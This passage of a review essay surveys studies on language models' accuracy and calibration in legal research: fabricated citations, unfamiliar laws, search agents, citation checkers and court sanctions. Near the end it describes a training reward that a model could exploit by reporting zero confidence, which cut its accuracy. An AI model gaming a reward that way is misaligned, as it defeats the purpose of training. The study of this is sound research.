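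That conclusion is plausible, but the averages don't prove it. Two groups with similar averages can still be easy to separate, for example if nearly all the correct responses have a confidence of 0.95 and nearly all the fabrications 0.90. Alrajeh doesn't report an AUROC or the full distribution of confidences. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a different legal test in which wrong answers also had an average confidence of 0.91. A threshold of 0.90 still removed many of them, but the researchers needed labelled answers to find that threshold.

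The paper also omits the average confidence for each law, which would best show whether unfamiliarity lowers confidence, but its other results give a partial answer. The Saudi law accounted for 82 of the 90 fabrications, so even if the models were completely certain of all eight GDPR fabrications, their confidence in the Saudi ones must have averaged at least about 0.90. That is at most about five points below their average on correct responses, most of which concerned the GDPR. Average confidence over all the Saudi questions may have been lower, because the models abstained on some of them.

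### The same problem in three cities

The two data-protection laws differ in length, age and wording, so questions about them can't match exactly. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) instead started from users' problems, rewriting 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit to remove any clue to location. In one, a tenant has waited 45 days for a deposit and asks how long the landlord can keep it. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro what law applies in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

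Two lawyers looked up each law and compared it with the model's summary. The table gives the share of responses with an error. The lawyers counted small errors, such as citing the wrong subsection, as well as large ones.

| Responses with an error | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
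| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |
| All | 45% | 55% | 61% |

Only 0.5% of responses cited a law that didn't exist. The models' usual error was to cite a real law but get the section or its contents wrong, as with the Saudi articles.

Differences between areas of law help to explain Sydney's poor result. Employment law in Australia is largely national, and the models did about as well on it in Sydney as in Los Angeles. They were wrong in 39% of the responses that cited the national Fair Work Act. The states make housing law, and the models were wrong in all 32 responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. A national law applies to more people and presumably has more written about it, so this pattern fits the idea that models do better on more familiar law. Family law fits less well, because it is also mostly national but the models had a higher error rate on it in Sydney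 than in Los Angeles.

How the law is organised may also matter. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. California collects most of its rules on a subject in one large code, so a model has fewer titles to recall. Curran and colleagues don't claim to know why the cities differ.

Curran and colleagues ran each question ten times and counted how many responses were word-for-word identical, rather than asking the models for their confidence. Error rates fell as the number of identical responses rose, with a rank correlation of −0.89. This correlation compares the error rates of groups of responses, so it overstates how well low agreement would identify a single bad answer. For GPT-4o alone, it was −0.60 and not statistically significant. They also don't report whether agreement was lower in Sydney than in Los Angeles, so we can't tell whether it falls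 on questions about an unfamiliar place.

### Comparisons that measured only accuracy

Within a single country, language models can cite some kinds of legal authority much less accurately than others. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus wrote answers to 21 essay questions, and a law graduate checked every reference to a statute or court decision. The models got 14.8% of the 2,575 statute references wrong and 66.9% of the 441 references to court decisions.

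This comparison of statutes and precedents uses the same country, language and exam questions for both. Precedents may be less familiar because fewer documents mention any one of them, which makes each citation closer to the arbitrary, rarely seen facts in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. But they may also be harder to cite, since a statute reference needs little more than the name of a code and an article number, while a precedent usually needs a court and a date as well.

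The models also differed in how often they cited. o3 produced 60% of all the references and 80% of the wrong ones, so the overall rates mostly reflect o3. GPT-4o gave fewer wrong references partly because it gave few references. Without examples or statutes in the prompt, 35% of o3's references were wrong, compared with 12% of GPT-4o's. Yet the legal experts gave o3's essays an average of 30 points out of 100 and GPT-4o's 16.

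When Choi and colleagues added the relevant statutes to a prompt that already contained example answers, Claude's error rate fell from 17.6% to 5.1% and o3's from 30.8% to 22.8%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Missing knowledge therefore explains some of the errors, but o3 still made many with the statutes in its prompt. The researchers didn't record the models' confidence, and all three models are now old.

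Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, gave nine models the same tasks on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The results mostly show how misleading comparisons between well-known and little-known legal systems can be. In one task, models had to say whether a Dutch document was a judgment or an advisory opinion. All nine scored above 99%, but the answer was often printed near the top of the document, and a simple keyword search scored 96%. After Ovcharov masked the words that revealed the answer, Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, close to chance, while Claude Sonnet 5's score hardly changed.

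An earlier version of the benchmark scored seven models too low on a similar Czech task, between 0.3% and 74.8%, because the scoring program rejected correct answers spelled with Czech accents. The corrected scores are between 69.8% and 93.1%, so the original ones weren't sound evidence about how models handle unfamiliar law. Ovcharov now treats comparisons between the countries as exploratory, partly because the answer options and the mix of courts differ. The benchmark doesn't measure confidence, and it tests reading more than memory because it gives the models the court decision to read.

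### Confident errors about a law that changed

A model can also get a well-known law wrong if the law has changed. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (August 2026), John, Singh and Panachakel tested three consumer services on 60 problems in Indian contract law. Fifty concerned settled doctrine, and the other ten concerned a 2018 amendment that made courts more likely to order people to carry out their contracts. They asked each service for a verdict, the supporting law and a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

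To measure dangerous mistakes, they defined the high-confidence error rate (HCER):

$$\text{HCER} = \frac{\text{wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or 10}}{\text{all verdicts}}$$

| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Right on the ten amendment cases | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Average confidence | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Errors with a confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 of 7 | 9 of 14 | 19 of 19 |
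| HCER | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |

Meta AI gave every one of its wrong verdicts a confidence of 9 or 10. It once treated the question of whether the amendment applies to older contracts as settled, with a confidence of 10, although India's Supreme Court had recalled its 2022 ruling on that question in late 2024. Perplexity, which searches the web, invented a seven-day notice period where the statute requires 30 days.

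John and colleagues warn that the HCER is not a formal measure of calibration. It depends heavily on how many problems a system gets wrong. A perfectly calibrated system that was 90% confident in every verdict would be wrong 10% of the time, so its HCER would be 10%, worse than ChatGPT's. The researchers also acknowledge that their prompt may have raised confidence, because it told each system to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict.

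They suggest that the systems did worse on the amendment because the many judgments written before 2018 outweigh the newer statute in the training data. Their results are consistent with this but give it little support. Each system got only one more amendment case wrong than it did of the ten ordinary cases on damages and contract terms, which mostly involved old law.

The same researchers surveyed 380 Indian law students, 79% of whom said they had come across a citation that an AI system had made up. Those who had seen several rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. Seeing fakes may teach students to check, but students who check more also find more fakes, and some of those who reported none may have missed them. The survey can't show how well students notice errors because it didn't give them any wrong answers to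 find.

### Earlier evidence from American courts

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Legal Fictions* that models answer questions about some courts much more accurately than others. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the United States federal courts and ran more than 800,000 queries about them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all long since replaced. On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

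Error rates were lowest for Supreme Court cases and highest for district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, the models did worst on the oldest and newest, and best on those from the later twentieth century. A court's reputation evidently doesn't reliably predict how well a model knows its decisions. Lawyers consider the appeals court for Washington, D.C. especially influential, but the models did worse on its cases than on those of any other appeals court.

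Dahl and colleagues estimated confidence from how often the model repeated its main answer in ten more runs. All four models were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate model but only the third best calibrated. Calibration was also worse for the lower courts, as one would expect if confidence doesn't fall enough on obscure cases.

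Some questions were harder for lower-court cases regardless of the model's knowledge of them. One was which court had decided the case. The citation shows the level of court, so a model could always identify the Supreme Court, but it had to choose among 13 appeals courts or 94 district courts, where a guess is less likely to be right.

The comparison within the Supreme Court avoids this problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked the court's cases by how central they are in their citation network. Error rates fell as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2 they fell sharply above the 90th percentile. The court, the language and the questions were the same throughout, so this is the clearest evidence that familiarity itself improves accuracy. But Dahl and colleagues don't report calibration by prominence.

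### Separating familiarity from everything else

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else differed | Measure of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and Saudi law (Alrajeh) | Subject, question types, languages of the questions | Age and length of the law, original language, use of separate regulations | Stated confidence |
| Three cities (Curran and colleagues) | The user's problem, English | How the law is organised | Agreement between responses |
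| Statutes and precedents (Choi and colleagues) | Country, language, exam questions | What a citation must contain | None |
| Five countries' courts (Ovcharov) | Task definitions | Language, answer options, mix of courts, answers printed in the text | None |
| Settled and amended law (John and colleagues) | Country, format of the questions | Legal issue, difficulty | Stated confidence |
| Prominent and obscure cases (Dahl and colleagues) | Court, language, questions | Content and age of the cases | Agreement, but not reported by prominence |

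Unequal difficulty is less of a problem for Alrajeh's direct questions than for most tests. An article number is an arbitrary fact that a model either remembers or has to guess, and guessing is easier with 43 articles than with 99. Someone with both laws open could probably answer either set of questions. The trap questions are less comparable because the Saudi system adds a complication by putting a deadline in separate regulations. Giving the models the full text of both laws would help test whether difficulty explains the gap in their performance. If they then answered both sets equally well, the original gap would have come from memory.

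Language is harder to rule out. Alrajeh varied the language of the questions, but the official text of the Saudi law is in Arabic, and much of the commentary on it probably is too. A model might learn less from an Arabic text than from an equally common English one. The Sydney results show that models can also do badly on a law written in English, so language can't fully explain such gaps.

The evidence that models make more errors about little-known law is fairly strong, because it comes from several study designs with different weaknesses. The evidence that their confidence doesn't fall to match is weaker, since it comes mainly from three models' fabricated citations to one Saudi statute, with some support from the older results on lower courts. Alrajeh plans to release the raw responses, which would let anyone calculate average confidence, ECE and AUROC separately for the two laws.

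## Legal research with sources, from benchmarks to court filings

A research agent can search for a statute or court decision and read it, as a lawyer would, instead of citing law from memory. Sources help a great deal, but an agent can find a real authority and still be confidently wrong about what it proves.

### From finding an authority to relying on it

Legal research has three main steps. First, a lawyer finds an authority that bears on the question. Next, they check that it is still in force and that the court hearing the case has to follow it. Then they check that it supports the claim they want to make about their client's situation.

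An agent's confidence can be misplaced at any of these steps. When it searches, it may settle on a relevant case without knowing that the search missed a more important one. When it checks whether the case is still good law, it may wrongly rely on the decision's text, which doesn't change when a higher court overturns it. When it applies a valid rule, it may overlook an exception that covers the client.

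*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives an example of a missed exception. Someone loses a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A federal rule sets a 30-day deadline for civil appeals, but its next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An agent could be right to be 99% confident that the 30-day rule exists and still be wrong to tell this person it applies. If they read that answer on day 40, they might give up an appeal they could still file.

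Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that researchers should judge a legal answer by whether its sources warrant its claims. A source warrants a claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's jurisdiction and situation, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal force the answer gives it. For example, a dissenting judge's opinion may support a claim word for word, but an answer can't present it as binding law. The same claim with the same citation can be warranted in one state but not another, so a grader has to record the context as well as the text.

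Simpler tests would miss the error about the appeal deadline because the rule exists, concerns appeal deadlines, and does say 30 days. Refusing to answer would avoid the error but also withhold the 60-day deadline, which the rule clearly supports.

Judging warrant requires someone with legal training to examine each important claim, and lawyers may disagree about how much a source supports. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their method on only six questions, with 18 answers they wrote by hand. Their test shows how the grading would work but not how often real models fail. Still, warrant is the right outcome to score an agent's confidence against, because a lawyer who sees "95%" beside a citation will assume that the citation supports the advice.

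### Agents that can search

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) is the best-known early test of commercial legal research tools. The tools searched for legal sources before answering, and vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. The study found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those figures describe older products, but they showed early on that adding search doesn't make legal answers reliable.

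Newer agents still often give incomplete answers. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions about American law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions and, for each one, an average of about nine criteria that a correct answer must meet. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and read what they found. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion and its citations were valid.

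| | Fully correct | Partial credit | Fully correct without tools | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% | 6.3% | 47 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 112 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 94 |

Search tools made a large difference, but using them more didn't necessarily help. Kimi made nearly four times as many tool calls as Claude and was fully correct about a third as often. This compares different models, so a given agent might still do better on questions it researches longer. But consulting many pages isn't enough to make an agent's answer trustworthy.

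An agent's calibration would depend heavily on what its confidence referred to. The attorneys gave the most weight to certain criteria, such as the central legal conclusion. Across all 13 models, agents met all of these top-weighted criteria in about 70% of runs, but only 27% of answers were fully correct. An agent that reported 70% confidence would look calibrated if it was predicting that it would meet all the top-weighted criteria, but overconfident by 43 percentage points if it was predicting a fully correct answer.

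The agents did worse when authorities conflicted. They were fully correct on 20.4% of questions that required reconciling several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others. They did about as well as usual on questions about whether a rule was still in force. Results also varied by area of law, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law. American family law is mostly state law, so it may be less familiar to the models, but its questions may also have been harder for other reasons.

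GPT-5.4 graded the answers. Its judgment of whether an answer was fully correct matched the majority of three attorneys 86.7% of the time, about as often as the attorneys agreed among themselves. Because graders disagree about some outcomes, even an ideal forecaster would lose some points.

Drozdov and colleagues didn't ask the agents for their confidence. They leave it to future work to measure whether agents admit uncertainty, ask for clarification or hand a question to a person when they should. *LabourCrew* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It uses a team of agents to answer labour-law questions and a gate that releases or withholds each answer. One check confirms that the cited source exists and that the quotation is exact, while another looks for missing or contradictory evidence, and each catches errors that the other misses. The error rate was 8.1% with a calibrated gate, within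 the limit its designers had set, and 14.7% with a simpler one. Because a gate can avoid errors by withholding answers, a low error rate is only useful if the gate still releases most of the good ones.

Ordinary users may also leave out facts that an attorney would include. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that legal benchmarks use questions that lawyers have already organized. Someone without a lawyer might ask about an appeal deadline without mentioning that the opponent was a federal agency. Lou and Shin cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that models silently filled in missing facts and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. They also cite Joren and colleagues (2025), who found that models became more confident when given extra context that still wasn't enough to answer the question. An agent could likewise become more confident after a long search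 that finds related cases but not the right one.

### When the right authority is missing

The October 2026 study *Commit or Abstain?* tests whether models detect that they haven't been given the right legal authority. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn from American court opinions. When judges cite a case, they often add a short note in brackets stating its holding, which is what the earlier court decided. In each question, the note is removed and the model must choose the right holding from five options. The four wrong options are real, similarly worded holdings from other cases.

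The researcher replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, and added a sixth option to every question saying that none of the holdings was right. In one altered question, a judge had declined to introduce a remedy that only looked better in hindsight. The substitute holding, about people who pursue a claim or remedy too late, shared some vocabulary with the passage but was unrelated to the cited case.

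Six of the models were ordinary generative ones. The other four were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In this example, all six generative models chose the substitute holding, while three of the four decision models chose the answer that none of the options was right.

| | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
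|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
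| GPT-4o mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong choices when no holding was right, partly because it abstains often in general. It also abstained on about a quarter of the questions that did have a right answer. Pplx-decider was better at distinguishing questions with a right answer from those without one, with an AUROC of 0.887 for its probability of "none", compared with 0.784 for Jev. However, it chose "none" only when that probability was high, which a user could correct by lowering the threshold.

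Gemini, a generative model, was better than the decision model pplx-decider at recognising questions with no right answer. It recognised 62.2% of them while abstaining on 4.2% of answerable questions. If pplx-decider's threshold were set so that it abstained on the same share of answerable questions, it would recognise 57.7%. The advantage of a decision model is that a law firm can choose how cautious it should be.

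The generative models gave only answers in the main experiment, but in a pilot on 1,000 questions the researcher also asked GPT-6 Luna for its confidence. When no holding was right, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91% in those choices. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions. GPT-6 Luna is only one inexpensive model, so the result may not apply to the strongest ones.

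The main experiment is similarly limited because its generative models were mostly small and cheap, and the researcher set their reasoning to the lowest level above none. The models also couldn't open the cited case, which would often have settled the question. The results therefore show how readily models guess from a short passage more than how well an agent would do with a database and an hour to work.

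The cases were probably familiar to the models, too. Given only the citation, Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time on a sample of the original questions, compared with 20% for guessing. Models could be worse at spotting a wrong holding from a court they know little about, but nobody has run this test on little-known law.

### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

The study tested an agreement gate, which accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option and otherwise sent the question to a person. The gate considerably reduced the number of wrong citations.

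| Share of 3,720 questions | Gemini alone | With the agreement gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct outcome | 78.5% | 78.0% |

For every 1,000 questions, the gate prevented about 90 wrong citations and caused about 97 unnecessary reviews, in which a person had to look at a question even though the right holding was among the options. The gate is therefore worth using if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary review, which is surely true of most court filings.

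Lawyers would have to read more than the table suggests. When no holding was right, the study counted it as a correct outcome if the gate sent the question to a person, but a lawyer would still have to find the missing authority. The benefit also depends on how often the right authority is missing. It was missing from 31% of these questions by design, and nobody knows how often it is missing in ordinary research.

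Agreement was much less useful in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment, where three models often made the same wrong prediction. In the legal study, a decision model may make different mistakes from a generative one because its developers trained it differently. But the study paired decision models only with generative ones, so a second generative model might have helped as much. The gate also can't catch errors when both models choose the same wrong holding, which happened in 9.4% of questions.

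### Reading the source

Models do much better when they can read the whole decision. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) gave seven models complete opinions from New York's highest court and asked whether each opinion supported, contradicted or didn't address a claim. A language model wrote the 3,396 claims in the style of the bracketed notes that lawyers put after citations. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 97% accuracy, but it had also helped to build the dataset, which may have favoured it.

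The models accepted 15.4% of claims that the opinion didn't address, compared with 4.3% of claims it contradicted. Llama 3.3 70B raised the first average by accepting nearly half of the unaddressed claims, but the other six models still accepted about 10%. The hardest unaddressed claims mentioned a relevant precedent that the opinion never cited.

Knowledge of the law sometimes made the models worse at this task. One opinion said that a defendant had violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law. A claim described the case as one about leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt, and at least six of the seven models marked the claim as supported by the opinion. The section does cover that offense, but Demir and Canbaz counted the answer as an error because the opinion didn't describe the offense. Many lawyers would accept the claim, so the error rate may somewhat overstate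 the practical problem. Relying on outside knowledge is more dangerous when a model applies a general rule to which the court made an exception.

A "supported" verdict is also less reliable when more of the citations being checked are bad. Opinions supported only a quarter of the claims in this test, and about 80% of the models' "supported" verdicts were right. If the opinions had supported 90% of the claims, with the same mix of errors among the rest, about 99% of those verdicts would have been right. A checker that reports 99% confidence because it was calibrated on careful briefs would be badly overconfident on a brief full of AI-generated citations.

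### Checking citations to obscure cases

Newer models can hallucinate more citations than older ones. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting requests to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match its reference. The rate was around 25% for the early models, fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

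Some of the rise may come from changes in what the models cite. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations. For GPT-4o, the median fell as low as 105. Newer models also put more citations in each document. An obscure case may suit the argument better, but the model is less likely to remember it correctly and a reader will find it harder to check. However, GPT-4o cited the least famous cases and had the lowest hallucination rate, so obscurity can't be the whole explanation.

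Liu and colleagues then tested whether agents could find bad citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them, such as invented cases, altered quotations and wrong page numbers. Another 300 excerpts came from earlier work on how models misstate holdings. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

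GPT-5 found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, largely because free databases often omit the official page breaks. Even a well-calibrated agent can't confirm a page number it can't see, but it would report low confidence instead of approving the citation.

One test used 132 correct citations that CourtListener didn't return. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 65.9% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 reported 25.0% because it more often checked other sources before deciding. GPT-5 confirmed 40 citations this way and left 33 unresolved when the evidence was inconclusive. Leaving a citation unresolved is a form of abstention, and the right response when a search can't settle whether a case exists.

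How confident an agent should be that a case is fake after an empty search depends on how complete the database is. Liu and colleagues note that Canada has a free national database with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so a recent Canadian case that doesn't appear there is probably fake. An American case missing from CourtListener may well be real. In a country that publishes few of its decisions online, an empty search would be even weaker evidence that a case is fake. An agent that learned from Canadian cases to treat missing cases as fake would therefore be overconfident in countries with less complete databases.

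### What court filings show

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.*, a trademark case in New York, a defence lawyer found cases through an internet search and put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026, and in October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who reported the problem. She said she didn't oppose using AI for legal research, but that the defence lawyer would have broken the rules just by citing cases he hadn't read.

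Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of such matters. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, it contained 2,203 on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it didn't support. Some entries also involve overturned decisions, so the list includes failures at every step of legal research.

Charlotin's list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because it doesn't try to count every use of AI in court. It includes matters in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. One bad filing in each of its 2,203 matters would be a rate of about 2% if people had used AI in 100,000 filings, but about 0.02% if they had used it in 10 million. Nobody knows which is closer, or how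 many errors judges missed.

The growth of the list is hard to interpret for the same reason. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Models could have become less reliable, but more people may also be using them, and judges may be checking more carefully now that they know about the problem.

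The mix of errors on the list is probably also skewed. Legal Reader describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which classified 53% of 3,609 recorded errors as invented citations and 26% as misrepresentations of real cases. A clerk can often spot an invented case with a quick search, but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the claim. Misrepresentations may therefore make up a larger share of actual errors than of recorded ones.

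LawDistrict found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. That share may reflect how many filings these people make rather than a higher error rate per filing than lawyers have. Lou and Shin report that about three-quarters of the civil cases filed in state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer.

Daniel Ho of Stanford, who co-wrote *Hallucination-Free?*, said in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) that "we know surprisingly little" about how likely legal AI systems are to make mistakes. To estimate an error rate, researchers could draw a random sample of filings, identify those prepared with AI, and check every citation in them, including those nobody had challenged. To measure calibration, they would also need the confidence each system reported when it produced each citation, which court records don't normally contain.

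## How tools change confidence, and when to call them

Search tools help a legal research agent answer many more questions correctly, but its confidence may rise by more or less than its accuracy. Confidence also affects whether the agent searches at all, because an agent that overrates its memory is less likely to look things up.

The effect on confidence may depend on the kind of tool. An evidence tool, such as web search, returns outside information that could be wrong, outdated or irrelevant. A verification tool, such as a program that runs code, returns the result of a deterministic check. If the code crashes, for example, the agent gets an error message.

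### Search and code execution

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of tool on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model could search for factual questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and could run Python code for mathematics problems from MATH-500 and the AIME competition.

For each tool, the researchers tested the model in three set-ups: without any tool, with the tool, and with the tool after reinforcement learning that trained the model to use it but did not reward accurate confidence. They measured average confidence on wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong in all three set-ups. This kept the questions the same, since search helps the model answer some it would otherwise get wrong.

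| | Accuracy: no tool | Tool | Tool and training | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Tool | Tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
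| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the agent more confident on questions it still got wrong, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this happens because a program can visibly fail, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The agent may assume that searching was enough of a check, or mistake a page that repeats the question's words for one that answers it. In one of their examples, the agent was almost certain of its answer even though the documents it had found contradicted each other. Xuan and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

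### Confident errors and overall calibration

The model in the experiment used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the difference in subject could explain some or all of the contrast between the two halves. Researchers could separate the effects of tool and subject by letting an agent search for help with mathematics and write database queries to answer factual questions.

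The mathematics prompts also differed in their examples. The prompt without a tool included one example answer, with a confidence of 94, while the prompt with a tool included two, with confidences of 94 and 85. If the model tends to copy such numbers, the 85 could account for part of the fall in confidence. Copying can't explain the rise with search, because the prompts with and without search both used 94.

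Average confidence on wrong answers also doesn't show whether the agent is calibrated overall. On Natural Questions, trained search raised this confidence by 7 points but raised accuracy by 28. If confidence was similar on correct answers, overconfidence fell from about 72 points to 52. On HotpotQA, overconfidence stayed at nearly 70 points. On MATH-500, the untrained code agent's confidence when wrong fell by 6 points, but its accuracy fell by 15, so it probably became more overconfident.

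A better search tool can greatly improve calibration without changing the agent. Xuan and colleagues tested their trained search agent on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. When the agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it got 34.8% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.610. With live web search, it got 76.2% right and had an ECE of 0.213. Running code didn't guarantee good calibration. Their trained code agent had an ECE of 0.151 on MATH-500 but 0.692 on the much harder AIME 2024.

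The kind of tool may therefore affect how confident an agent is when it's wrong, but overall calibration seems to depend more on how often the tool leads to a right answer. Confident errors still matter, because a lawyer using an agent that searches may get fewer wrong answers but have less warning about the ones that remain.

### Larger models and harder searches

The first version of the study, which Xuan and colleagues released in January 2026, tested only small models. The July version repeats the comparison on Qwen2.5-72B, without the training. Search raised confidence on wrong answers from 0.908 to 0.914 on Natural Questions and from 0.846 to 0.863 on HotpotQA, while running code lowered that confidence by 2 to 5 percentage points. Both tools moved confidence in the same direction as in the small model, but the effect of search is less than two percentage points, and both models come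 from the same developer.

Many agents are also very overconfident on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested two models and found that answers given with 90% to 94% confidence were right at most 53% of the time. Confidence was still useful for ranking answers, since accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70% and more than double the overall average when it was above 95%. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) tested five consumer search products on a Chinese version of the benchmark in April 2025. They got between 8% and 26% of the questions right, with calibration errors of 39% to 65%.

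*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) compares models more fairly because every agent searches the same fixed collection of documents. BM25 searches by keyword, while Qwen3-Embed-8B uses a language model to find related text.

| | Search method | Right answers | Searches per question | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | 14.6% | 10 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-Embed-8B | 35.4% | 9 | 55% |
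| o3 | BM25 | 49.3% | 26 | 13% |

With the same keyword search, o3's calibration error was less than a fifth of GPT-4.1's, so search evidently doesn't make every model severely overconfident. But we can't tell from these results whether search raised either model's confidence, because they don't include answers given without it. Both models are also now old.

Calibration also depends on when an agent is asked for its confidence. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked small search agents for their confidence after each search and again after the final answer. For all four agents they compared, confidence had a lower ECE after the last search than after the answer, though the agent had seen the same documents both times. For some agents, confidence after the answer was slightly better at ranking answers.

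To find out why, Xu and colleagues altered one agent's internal state at the point just after it stated its earlier confidence. This shifted the later confidence considerably, while altering the state at the end of the answer had little effect. The later number therefore seems to depend more on the earlier one than on reassessing the answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents are also overconfident because they tend to justify an action they have already chosen instead of criticising it. Asking a search agent for its confidence before it writes the answer is an easy precaution.

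### A reward for accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence in search agents through training. One existing reward gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between confidence and outcome. An answer given with zero confidence earns nothing whether it is right or wrong, so a model can avoid losses by giving up and reporting zero confidence. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model with this reward, its ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.091, but its accuracy fell to 22.3%, compared with 43.1% under the ordinary reward.

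Their alternative keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart. If *q* is the model's confidence, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

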